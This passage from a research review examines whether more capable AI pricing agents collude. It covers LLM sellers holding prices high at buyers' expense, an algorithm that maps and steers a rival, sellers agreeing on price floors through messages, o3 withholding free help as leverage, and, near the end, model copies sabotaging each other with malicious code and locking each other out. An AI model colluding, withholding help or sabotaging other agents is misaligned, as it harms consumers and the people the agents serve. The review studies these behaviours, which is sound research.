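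With the first interface, the agent could also get a predictable rival to raise its price. One rival followed a simple rule, raising its price by a step after every sale and lowering it by a step after every period without one. From period 3 the agent matched this rival's price, so the two split the buyers. This counted as a sale under the rule, so the rival raised its price and the agent followed. By period 21 both charged the maximum.

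A fast learner was much harder for the language model to lead to a high price. An algorithm that used full information about what each price would have earned slightly undercut the model's high price and took 71 percent of the profit over 300 periods. After about 200 periods the model stopped pricing high, and both prices fell to about 0.19. The model's high price lasted only against rivals that learned slowly, priced predictably or shared the profit.

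### When consistent answers make high prices stable

Many firms may rent the same model, and most will want it to give similar answers to similar questions. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) shows mathematically how this desire for consistency can raise prices. The shared model in the paper has a propensity, its underlying tendency to favour high prices, and an output fidelity, the degree to which its answers follow that tendency. Retraining changes the propensity over time.

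The two-price game from the earlier sections shows why consistency could matter. In that game, the high price looks more profitable once the rival matches a seller's price more than about 69 percent of the time. Suppose the shared model favours the high price half the time and the low price half the time, and each seller's answer follows the price it currently favours with probability f. The two answers then match with probability f² + (1 − f)², which rises above 69 percent at about f = 0.8. At f = 0.7 they match 58 percent of the time, so the low price looks more profitable. At f = 0.9 they match 82 percent of the time, so the high price looks more profitable, and retraining on those results would make the model favour it more strongly.

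Cao and Hu prove that their model has a threshold of this kind. Below it, competitive pricing is the only long-run outcome. Above it, both competitive and collusive pricing are stable, and the initial propensity determines which one the market reaches. With perfect fidelity, the market becomes fully collusive unless the propensity starts at one of its extremes. Less frequent retraining makes collusion more persistent, because a large batch of results averages out the lucky streaks of low prices that can tip the model back towards competition.

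The experiments above can't test this because they all used models with fixed weights. But Lee's Claude and Gemini agents gave the same opening price in every run, which shows that real models can be consistent even at ordinary randomness settings.

### Larger models and more reasoning

A few experiments come closer to changing capability alone, by comparing models from one family or changing the reasoning effort of a single model. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) reports a Δ of 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.56 for GPT-5 and 0.37 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and values below −0.4 for small open models. The two Claude models belong to the same generation, so the gap between them suggests that size raises prices, but the experimental setup also matters. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.79 in Lee's experiment, which had four sellers and so should have made collusion harder. The difference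 between its results in the two experiments was about two thirds as large as the difference between the two Claude models.

In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, model size made little difference. A seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high, and larger versions behaved similarly. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* found that patient agents built on GPT-5-mini charged 57 percent more than the competitive price, while those built on DeepSeek-R1 charged 22 percent more. It also found that putting a large and a small model in the same market doesn't by itself prevent high prices.

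The most direct test of reasoning effort used GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in any of these tests. Bichler and colleagues used it for two sellers in their winner-takes-all market, one with a raw price history and the other with a summary. Without reasoning, both charged the maximum of 0.36 in almost every period and shared the profit equally. With medium reasoning, the price buyers paid fell only to 0.34, but one seller took 96 percent of the profit. When both sellers saw the raw history and used medium reasoning, they alternated between undercutting and restoring the high price, for an average price of 0.29. More reasoning seems to have made the sellers less likely to share without making them competitive. However, each setup was run only once, and the randomness setting changed along with the reasoning.

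### Capability, disposition or interface

Interface and disposition explain more of these results than capability does. With Gemini 3 Flash, changes to the interface lowered prices from about the monopoly level to nearly the competitive level. With a fixed interface, the four models in Lee's experiment ranged from earning none of the monopoly rent to earning more than three quarters of it. Larger models or more reasoning raised prices in some comparisons, lowered them in others and sometimes made little difference. Interface and disposition are harder to rank against each other, because the interface experiments relied mainly on one model and Lee used only one interface.

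Some behavior that looks like disposition could still reflect capability. GPT-5 nano was the cheapest of Lee's four models, and its aimless drift looks more like a lack of skill than a disposition toward high prices. *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish and colleagues' team, offers a way to separate the two. It gives a model one score for how much it colludes in a duopoly and another for how well it finds the most profitable price when it has no rival. The duopoly results are small and preliminary so far, but scoring many models on both measures would show whether the tendency to collude rises with skill.

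Capability seems to matter among weaker models. A model that can't find a good price on its own may charge far too much or sell below cost, and neither reveals much about collusion. Above that level, the interface helps determine which skills the model uses. If a firm switches to a stronger pricing model and changes nothing else, prices could rise or fall. The Munich experiments suggest that buyers will pay more if competing firms all start showing their agents each other's raw price histories, even if the model stays the same.

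## Markets where one agent is more capable than another

Most of the experiments so far gave every seller the same algorithm or model. But firms buy pricing tools at different times and from different suppliers, so a capable agent will often face a weaker one.

The stronger agent could exploit the weaker one, as Hettich's DQN agent did when it undercut a slow Q-learner. The two could also fail to coordinate, which would keep prices close to the competitive level, as in Lee's markets with one of each model. Or one agent could raise its price and the other could follow, which would cost buyers about as much as collusion between equally capable agents.

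### Language models with unequal patience, data and size

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, tests several kinds of inequality in the standard pricing game. It starts from the grim-trigger threshold in the first section and adds ρ, the chance that the rival notices an undercut. If g is the gain from undercutting once and L the loss in each later period of competition, a seller keeps its price high when

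discount factor ≥ g / (g + ρL)

In the two-price game from the earlier sections, g is 0.0304 and L is 0.1146. The threshold is 0.21 if the rival notices every undercut and 0.73 if it notices one in ten. Both sellers must meet their thresholds, so collusion ends if either seller is impatient or can't see its rival's prices.

The experiments used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each agent saw its costs, its discount factor, its last plan and up to 100 periods of results, but not the demand formula. The discount factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. Each pairing had ten runs. A run ended once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods.

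| Pairing | Periods until the run ended | Price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Patient and short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the rival's prices, one doesn't | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1,000 | 1.51 | 2% |
| Patient agent and learning Q-learner | 1,000 | 1.58 | 8% |
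| 32B and 14B models, both patient | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |

Unequal patience and unequal data both lowered the price, as the model predicts, but it stayed above the competitive level. A seller can profit just by holding a fixed price, as in the section on opponent modelling, so threats aren't needed to explain the remaining markup. In one run with unequal patience, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the short-sighted one about 1.60. If the patient agent held its price fixed at 1.65, the other's most profitable reply would be 1.55, which would put the average price 9 percent above the competitive one.

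Unequal data had a similar effect. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60. The better-informed agent first tried to raise the price, got no response, and ended at 1.55, close to its most profitable reply of 1.53. A more capable agent might have worked out the missing prices from its own sales, because when a rival cuts from 1.60 to 1.55, the share of potential buyers who choose a seller at 1.60 falls from 45 to 41 percent.

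Giving one seller less information can also hurt buyers if the sellers would otherwise compete. In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) studied petrol retailers after an antitrust settlement cut one firm off from detailed data on its rivals' prices, and found that price competition weakened. They argue this happened because a firm that can't see its rivals' prices is in effect committed to its own.

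The pairings that differ in patience or data use the same model for both sellers and vary its instructions or interface. The Q-learner pairings involve a real difference in learning ability, but the Q-learners may have been poorly trained. With the reported exploration setting, β = 0.004, a Q-learner makes only about 250 random choices during training, or one for every 13 entries in a Q-table of the usual size. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's Q-learners also colluded very little with Q-learners from other training runs, so their difficulty may not be specific to language models. Because the Q-learner pairings never met the 5 percent rule, the table shows the lower of the two final prices, which makes them look more competitive than an average would.

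### A larger model and a smaller one

Pairing a 32B model with a 14B model comes closest to changing capability alone, and it barely lowered the price, though the agents took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues examined, the larger model changed its price 48 times in the first 344 periods and the smaller one 83 times. The smaller model then settled at about 1.80, and the larger one went slightly below it, to 1.75.

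Keppo and colleagues call the larger model the leader because its price was steadier and the smaller model moved towards it. At the final prices, the larger model earns 0.343 per period, slightly more than half of the monopoly profit, and the smaller model earns 0.300. In Lee's markets, by contrast, Gemini led the price increase but DeepSeek earned more.

People can lead prices in this way too. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) studies an urban petrol market in which the dominant firms used price leadership and price experiments to show the other firms which pricing to settle on. The transition took three years.

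However, the experiment doesn't establish that the size difference helped, because Keppo and colleagues never paired two 14B models. Such a pair might also have reached 1.78. This is plausible because even a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 kept prices high in the study described in the last section.

Differences in settings can help Q-learners collude, but firms may have no reason to choose different settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* simulated a million pairs of Q-learner settings. Among the pairs with the best joint results, all the highly collusive ones had unequal settings. None of these highly collusive pairs was the equilibrium described in the section on exploration.

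In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs per pairing, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average price fell to 2.00 when the agents were unequally patient and to 2.09 when they had unequal data. If both sellers charge 2.31, each earns 0.239, barely more than under competition, while at 2.00 each earns 0.333, almost the monopoly profit. Unequal patience could therefore have helped the sellers as well as the buyers.

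### Three, four and five sellers

Keppo and colleagues also added more patient 32B agents. They compared every result with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The last column corrects for this.

| Sellers | Price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Reported rise | Corrected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% | 22% |
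| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% |

Three sellers settled on exactly the monopoly price of 2.00, although they could have chosen it because it is a round number. Four sellers took 542 periods to settle, compared with 208 for three. Five sellers never met the 5 percent rule, and their figure is again the lowest final price, so the average rise was more than 15 percent. Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion, but buyers facing five sellers still paid noticeably more than under competition.

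### Learning a rival's algorithm

Exploitation doesn't always help buyers. Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023), in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, built an attacker that works out how a rival's algorithm reacts and then plans around it. The rival is a Q-learner that has finished training and always gives the same reply to the same pair of prices. The attack has three steps:

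1. The attacker tries different prices and records each reply, until it has seen every pair of prices it can reach. This took at most 1,753 periods, or 12 days at one price every ten minutes.
2. It searches this map for the repeating sequence of prices that gives it the highest average profit.
3. It steers the rival into that sequence and keeps it there.

Rocher and colleagues ran the attack against three Q-learners from earlier research, each in its own market. The table lists the rival's profit first.

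| Rival's design and market | Two Q-learners | Attack | Equal sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesauro and Kephart, cheapest seller takes all | 0.002 and 0.003 | 0 and 0.600 | 0.300 each |
| Klein, same but demand falls with price | 0.091 each | 0 and 0.243 | 0.091 each |
| Calvano and colleagues, logit demand | 0.278 and 0.233 | 0.229 and 0.363 | 0.255 each |

The logit market is equivalent to the standard duopoly. In one illustration of the attack in that market, the rival's price corresponds to 1.82 and the attacker's to 1.64. Buyers' surplus at those prices is about 0.50, compared with 0.715 under competition. The attacker earns more than half of the monopoly profit, and its victim earns slightly more than it would under competition. Hettich's DQN agent helped buyers by undercutting, but an agent that plans further ahead can keep its rival's price high and so needs to undercut only a little.

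The victim can retrain. When Rocher and colleagues let the two sides retrain and attack in turn over ten rounds, profits generally fell, and in the Tesauro and Kephart market both sellers ended up with almost nothing. The attacker can avoid this by choosing the sequence that gives both sellers the same high profit, so that the rival's owner has little reason to intervene. Rocher and colleagues call this adversarial collusion.

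Equal sharing raised profits substantially only in the Tesauro and Kephart market, where two ordinary Q-learners had competed away nearly all their profit. In the other two markets, it gave the sellers about as much as two Q-learners already earned. The attacker can also take more than an equal share without reducing its rival's profit enough to be noticed. In the logit market, it earned 0.360 while keeping the rival's profit at 0.242, close to its level before the attack.

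These results depend on the rival staying predictable long enough for the attacker to map its behavior. With three sellers, the number of price combinations to map grows from 625 to 15,625. Equal sharing also lowered total earnings when there were three sellers. In the logit market, they earned 0.415 in total when they shared almost equally and 0.576 when the attacker took as much as it could. The researchers supplied the search method, so the experiment shows what an agent could gain from a good model of its rival, not that a pricing agent would learn to build one. However, the Munich language model did bring a rival using a much simpler rule to the maximum price within 21 periods.

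### Faster pricing

A seller that reacts faster can raise prices even if it is no better at learning. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2019), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two retailers could change prices within the hour, one changed them daily and two changed them once a week. For the same products, the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more than the fastest one.

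A slow seller knows that a fast rival will undercut any price it sets, so it gains less from pricing low. In the standard duopoly, the slow seller charges about 1.63 and the fast one 1.54, the same prices as when one seller commits to a fixed price against a no-regret learner. In a simulation based on the five retailers, Brown and MacKay estimated that unequal speed raised average prices by 5 percent and lowered consumer surplus by 4 percent.

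Speed has a much larger effect when the fast seller also commits to a rule. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example in which the competitive price is 1.00 and the price that maximises joint profit is 2.00. The fast seller charges 1.93 as long as its rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges anything else, the fast seller instantly switches to its most profitable reply. The rival therefore gains nothing by cutting its price, even though it cares only about today's profit.

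The same calculation for the standard duopoly gives prices of about 1.85 for the fast seller and 2.05 for its rival. The fast seller earns 0.425, the rival earns 0.237, and buyers' surplus is 0.321, slightly lower than under monopoly. In Keppo and colleagues' model, a short-sighted seller ends collusion because it ignores punishment that comes in a later period. If the other seller replies instantly, the punishment comes in the same period.

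The rival can learn to charge more without knowing about the rule. Brown and MacKay also consider a seller that sees only its own prices and profits and adjusts gradually towards whatever earns more. If the fast seller quickly follows every cut, its rival gains few buyers by cutting and learns to raise its price. A weak learner is easier to mislead in this way than one that tracks its competitor's prices. This works only if the fast seller sticks to its rule, even though it could earn more in the short run by undercutting its rival once the rival has raised its price.

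### People against a trained algorithm

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, by Tobias Werner, compares every mix of people and Q-learners in markets with two or three sellers. Sixty simulated buyers each pay up to 4 for one unit from the cheapest seller. Prices are whole numbers, and the competitive price is 1. The Q-learners trained against copies of themselves. In the mixed markets, Werner used a trained Q-learner that had stopped learning and played win-stay lose-shift. The table gives average prices.

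| | No algorithm | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
| Three sellers | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, while replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. The average price in the mixed markets combines very different outcomes. Werner estimates that by the last game, 61 percent of people facing one algorithm cooperated at a price of 4. Another 29 percent charged 3 whenever the algorithm returned to 4, then charged 1 while it punished them. Buyers in this second group of markets paid 2 on average instead of 4.

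This exploitation earned less than cooperation against one algorithm (105 per period compared with 120) but more against two (100 compared with 80). Prices were lowest when two people faced one algorithm, because the algorithm keeps charging 4 only if everyone else does, and the two people rarely managed to coordinate.

People set higher prices as they gained experience. Two human sellers averaged 2.14 in their first game and 2.84 in their third, and three human sellers rose from 1.57 to 2.40. Werner also tested pairs of algorithms that punished for longer and that a person couldn't profitably exploit. Prices were lower with these more sophisticated algorithms than with win-stay lose-shift, probably because people found their strategies harder to understand.

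### What German petrol stations can show

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. A station might adopt software because its market is changing anyway, so they used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to isolate the software's effect. They found that margins in two-station markets rose by 28 percent when both stations adopted, but not when only one did.

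Werner's two-seller markets followed the same pattern. The result also fits the idea that different kinds of agent struggle to coordinate, but it fits less well with Brown and MacKay's models, in which one fast seller is enough to raise prices. The average could also show no change because the adopter undercut its neighbour in some markets and led the price up in others.

The study compares stations with and without software, so it provides little evidence about the difference between better and worse software. Adoption may have changed at the same time how fast a station reacted, what data it used and how consistently it priced. Two adopters may also have had the same supplier. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that the supplier acts as a hub that coordinates its customers, which could raise margins even if the software isn't especially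 capable. A field test of capability would need markets where both stations already used pricing software and only one of them upgraded.

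## Auctions, trading and social dilemmas

So far, nearly all the third parties have been buyers facing sellers who set prices. Learning agents also bid in auctions, trade assets and decide how much to produce, and outsiders can lose money in these settings too when the agents hold back from competing. If the pattern from pricing holds here, better learning should eliminate the extra profits that depend on mistakes and preserve those that depend on effective threats.

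### Low bids at the auctioneer's expense

Websites sell advertising space through automated auctions, and one advertiser's software may enter thousands a day. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated a simple version with two Q-learners bidding for an item worth 1 to each. The learners could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the loser's bid. Competition should push bids to 0.95 in the second-price auction and to 0.90 or 0.95 in the first-price auction.

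After a million auctions, the second-price bidders had reached 0.95, but the first-price bidders paid only 0.24 on average over 1,000 runs. Each of them earned 0.38 per auction instead of 0.025, a Δ of 0.79. The item always sells and is worth the same to either bidder, so, unlike in the pricing game, no trades are lost and the bidders gain exactly what the auctioneer loses.

The bidders have no memory and can't retaliate, so bidding this low is a mistake by both. If both bid 0.25, each wins half the auctions and earns 0.375 on average, but a bid of 0.30 would win every auction and earn 0.70. Exploring for longer doesn't correct the error. When the bidders kept experimenting in one auction in 1,000 over 100 million auctions, they cycled between low bids and mostly bid far below the competitive level.

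Banchio and Skrzypacz explain the cycle by what happens after one bidder raises its bid. Suppose both bid 0.30 in a first-price auction and earn 0.35 each. One tries 0.40, wins every time and earns 0.60. The other starts losing, experiments, and in time also bids 0.40, which leaves each earning 0.30. Both may still have records of earning more at the lower bid, so they try it again, and eventually they do so at the same time. A first-price winner also gains by cutting its bid to just above its rival's. A second-price winner has no such reason to lower its bid, because its own bid doesn't affect what it pays. When Banchio and Skrzypacz made the bidders experiment more with low bids, bids in second-price auctions also ended below the competitive level.

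The agents stopped bidding low in first-price auctions once the auctioneer revealed the rival's bid and they used it for counterfactual learning. Counterfactual learning also removed mutual error in the pricing experiments. Google began telling bidders the minimum bid needed to win when it moved its display auctions to the first-price format in 2019.

In the Munich experiments with language models, by contrast, hiding the rival's price lowered prices. A memoryless Q-learner can use its rival's bid only to find a better bid. An agent with memory and foresight could also use it to detect and punish overbidding. A disclosure rule that protects the auctioneer from simple bidders may therefore help more capable ones collude.

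The auction results also depend heavily on the learning algorithm and its settings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) finds that the collusive outcome depends on the Q-learners' starting estimates, which Banchio and Skrzypacz had set higher than any bid could earn. In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023), the auction format made almost no difference to revenue when the bidders were Q-learners. Second-price auctions earned more with contextual bandits, which take the details of each auction into account, and first-price auctions earned more with pacing algorithms, which spread a budget over time. Fish and colleagues report that their language-model results extend to auctions.

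### Trading agents that collude by skill or by mistake

In financial markets, traders who know what an asset is worth can collude by trading less aggressively on that knowledge. If they all buy an underpriced asset heavily, its price rises towards the true value and little profit remains. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning speculators who trade a new asset each period and know its value. The other participants are noise traders who buy and sell at random, investors who ignore news about the asset, and a market maker who sets the price. Trading is zero-sum, so any extra profit for the speculators comes from these participants. Prices also become less informative when the speculators collude.

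The speculators can't see each other's orders, but they remember the last price and the last asset's value. When there is little noise and many investors ignore news, an unusually large price movement suggests that someone traded heavily. The speculators learned to trade cautiously after moderate price movements and heavily after large ones, so a speculator that traded heavily in one period faced tougher competition in the next. This pattern, which economists call a price-trigger strategy, appeared in nearly all of the 1,000 runs at low noise levels.

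With a lot of noise, the agents can't infer enough about each other's orders from the price to support such a threat. They still earned more than under competition because they had wrongly learned to avoid large orders. Suppose a large order earns 12 on average and a small one earns 10, but noise adds or subtracts 18 for the large order and 5 for the small one. An agent starts with accurate estimates, uses a learning rate of 0.1 and ignores future profit. After two consecutive bad periods, its estimate for the large order falls from 12 to 8.6. It switches to small orders, and the low estimate stays uncorrected until the agent happens to try a large order again. Two good periods would instead raise the estimate to 15.4, but the agent would then keep placing large orders, and their results would bring the estimate back towards 12.

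Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". The two respond differently to market conditions:

| | Learned punishment | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | little noise and many investors who ignore news | much noise, or few such investors |
| Effect of more noise | less collusion | more collusion |
| Effect of more patience | more collusion | little change |
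| Effect of fewer speculators | more collusion | more collusion |

An agent that averaged over more periods, or deliberately retried large orders, should correct the bias. In the noisy markets, better learning should therefore bring competition, because no price-trigger equilibrium exists there in Dou and colleagues' theory. The improvement might have to be substantial, since the bias persisted across a wide range of learning rates and exploration schedules. In the quiet markets, the threat should remain even with better learning. However, Dou and colleagues checked only that small changes of strategy were unprofitable, and a full search like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran on pricing agents might still find a profitable change.

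In these markets, a high Δ can also correspond to a small gain in profit. At a low noise level, Δ was about 0.75, but the speculators earned only about 10 percent more than under competition, because even full collusion would have raised their profits by only about 13 percent.

### Firms that divide the market

Firms can also avoid competing by each keeping to its own product or region. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) has two language-model firms choose how much of two goods to produce over 50 rounds, with no way to send messages. The price of each good is 100 minus half the total quantity of it produced. In the main setting, firm 1 makes good A for 40 per unit and good B for 50, and firm 2's costs are reversed.

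Under competition, each firm sells about 47 units of the good it makes at lower cost and 27 of the other, and both goods sell for 63.3. If each firm sells only its lower-cost good and sets the monopoly quantity, it sells 60 units at a price of 70. Each firm's profit then rises from 1,444 to 1,800 per round, and buyers' surplus falls by a third. In a run with GPT-4.1 that Lin and colleagues present as representative, each good ended up with one seller, and buyers' surplus was 73 percent of its level under competition.

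Firms with different costs have an innocent reason to specialise, but the same model also divided the market when the costs were almost equal, at 49 and 50. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but a few of these also restricted output enough to hurt buyers, so a high market share alone is a poor measure of harm.

Firms that had left a market never returned. Lin and colleagues interpret this as fear of retaliation, which would make sense for a patient firm, since in the main setting re-entering would earn 200 in the first round but cost 356 in every later round if full competition resumed. But they didn't test this by forcing a firm to re-enter and watching the response. The agents also saw only the last 15 rounds of data, so a firm that had been away longer may have stayed out because its data no longer showed that re-entry was profitable. In that case, an agent with longer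 records would return.

### What messages change

Agents with a message channel can propose a collusive price instead of having to find one by trial and error. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight sellers paid the same wholesale price and were each told to maximise their own profit. With a private channel, the sellers had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin".

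Without the channel, the sellers matched each other's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic describes this as collusion too, but sellers with identical products and costs would also charge the same price under perfect competition. The account doesn't give the price level, so the matching alone can't show that buyers paid more. It also doesn't compare weaker and stronger models in this game.

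*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 13 models. Three buyers and three sellers traded in an auction for eight rounds and could send each other messages. Their instructions were to maximise profit and didn't suggest coordinating. Another language model, o3, then read each game's log and gave it an "illegality score" out of 10.

Reasoning models scored 7 or higher more often than non-reasoning models from the same developer. DeepSeek R1 did so in 71 percent of games, compared with 26 percent for DeepSeek V3. The rates for OpenAI's o4-mini and o3 were 62 and 51 percent, compared with 23 percent for GPT-4o. Grok 4 had the highest rate at 75 percent, and Grok 3 Beta, without reasoning, had the lowest at 19 percent.

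This is some of the clearest evidence that reasoning helps agents collude when they can talk, but it measures the agents' messages rather than the prices paid. In some of the messages that o3 flagged, a buyer and a seller were agreeing on a price, which is ordinary bargaining. In one, a DeepSeek R1 seller arranged a trade with a buyer to undercut the other sellers. Even so, the sellers' explicit price floors and turn-taking schemes are hard to explain as competition.

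A communication channel may also make capability less important, because even a weak language model can write "let's all charge 70". The agents would still have an incentive to undercut the agreed price, so they need a threat or some other reason to keep to it.

### Collusion as cooperation

Collusion between sellers is a kind of cooperation in a repeated game, at the buyers' expense. This suggests that if more capable agents are better at cooperating in repeated games, they should also be better at colluding. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that the methods they use to help language models cooperate could also support collusion when agents disregard the interests of others.

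Experiments with people support the first premise. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped people by their scores on an intelligence test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma within their group. Cooperation started at similar rates, then became almost complete in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. The gap grew from small but persistent differences in how people responded when their partner had cooperated. It disappeared when the game was less likely to continue after each round.

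That last result fits the theory of collusion well, because intelligence helped where future losses could outweigh the gain from defecting and made no difference where the future mattered less. It also suggests that the high-scoring players were following their long-run interest rather than simply being nicer.

Han, Huffman and Liu report that, in actual pricing, managers with greater cognitive skill are better at avoiding price wars. This bears more directly on whether capability harms third parties, because customers lose the benefit of lower prices when managers avoid a price war. But cognitive skill was not randomly assigned, and the relationship may arise because firms in less competitive markets attract more skilled managers. The evidence also only compares people with one another, and it may not carry over to language models, which can differ in disposition as well as capability.

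### Language models in one-shot and repeated games

Several recent studies seem to show the opposite. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning models cooperate less than other models in social dilemmas, games where each player gains by defecting but all do better if everyone cooperates. In their own experiments, reasoning made little difference when a game was played only once. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B and both versions of Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) nearly always defected. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

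A selfish, competent player should defect in a game played once. Only the repeated games can provide evidence about collusion. In those games, each round had an 80 percent chance of leading to another, and the models saw the last three rounds.

The table shows what each model earned against the mix of all six. The first two columns average over four games and are scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column covers only the traveller's dilemma, in unscaled points.

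| Model | Played once | Repeated | Traveller's dilemma, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 3.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 3.34 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 3.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 2.70 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 2.37 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 3.08 |

The model that cooperated most in single games earned the least in repeated ones. Models that cooperate little in a one-shot test can therefore be the better cooperators when cooperation is rewarded, as the argument from cooperation predicts. The two Gemini rows are the cleanest comparison of reasoning, but they show almost no difference.

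The traveller's dilemma is the closest of these games to pricing. Each player names a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one also takes 2 from the other. If both name 5, each gets 5, but a player who undercuts to 4 gets 6. The same incentive to undercut applies at each lower price until both name 2.

Repetition should make the top price easy to sustain. A player who undercuts gains 1 now but loses 3 in every later round if the other player switches permanently to 2, so a 25 percent chance of another round is enough to deter undercutting. Sustaining cooperation in the same study's prisoner's dilemma requires a 50 percent chance. Yet the models got only 36 percent of the way from full defection to full cooperation in the traveller's dilemma, compared with 77 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B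 often undercut in the first round. The models did worse despite the weaker incentive to defect, which suggests that they lacked skill or familiarity. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models do well in the prisoner's dilemma partly because their training text discusses it so often.

Market selection could make up for this shortfall. Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn more. In the repeated games, average welfare rose from 0.59 to 0.99, and players in the traveller's dilemma ended up choosing the highest price, 5. In single games, the same process reduced the already low level of cooperation. Firms that choose pricing models by profit might likewise end up with models that keep each other's prices high, even if the typical available model tends to undercut. The simulation reused payoffs from a few recorded games between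 the six models, so it is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

Welfare also depends on whether agents keep the same partner. It was only 0.23 to 0.32 when partners changed every round and players could see each other's records. Local sellers usually face the same rivals every day, so their situation is closer to the repeated games with a fixed partner.

### Withholding help and undercutting

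Some models also fail to cooperate even when cooperating would not reduce their own earnings. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, gave ten copies of a model 100 pieces of information to share. Each copy needed pieces held by the others to complete its tasks. Sending a piece neither raised nor lowered the sender's own earnings, and every copy had instructions to maximise the group's revenue.

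Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79 percent of the tasks that perfect play would have completed. The smaller o3-mini completed 50 percent, while o3, a more capable model in the same family, completed only 17 percent. Across all eight models, performance correlated only weakly (0.16) with scores on a popular chatbot ranking. With so few models, that estimate is imprecise, and its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8.

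Yadav and colleagues then automated parts of the exchange to test whether the models were unwilling to help or unable to do the tasks. When the system answered every request on o3's behalf, o3 reached 95 percent of perfect play. When the system made the requests and o3 only had to answer them, it reached 15 percent, so o3 understood the tasks but didn't share. o3-mini reached only 17 percent in the same test, which suggests that the weaker model was hardly more willing to help, despite its much better overall result.

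o3's behavior in Yadav and colleagues' game is weak evidence that it is unlikely to collude. An agent that does nothing in that game fails the group, whereas a seller that does nothing after the price has risen in a pricing game is cooperating with its rivals. Holding a high price can also be profitable for the seller, but sending information earned o3 nothing. o3 often described information as leverage in its private reasoning, and its output nearly tripled when Yadav and colleagues paid senders a bonus worth 10 percent of a task for each piece. An agent that bargains over free help and responds to small payments could be quite good at colluding.

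Four models appear both in this experiment and in the auctions with messages:

| Model | Share of perfect play when helping was free | Auctions judged collusive |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 51% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 39% |

The two less helpful models colluded more often than the two more helpful ones, so this comparison doesn't support the idea that helpful models also tend to collude. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and Claude Sonnet 4 played the auctions without reasoning.

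The ability to resolve conflicts may also develop separately. Anthropic gave three copies of a model contradictory orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages. The copies sabotaged each other's work, sometimes with malicious code. Mythos 5 eventually reached a truce in 98 percent of 120 runs, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. But the Mythos models often locked out the other copies before agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness doesn't simply follow from other capabilities.

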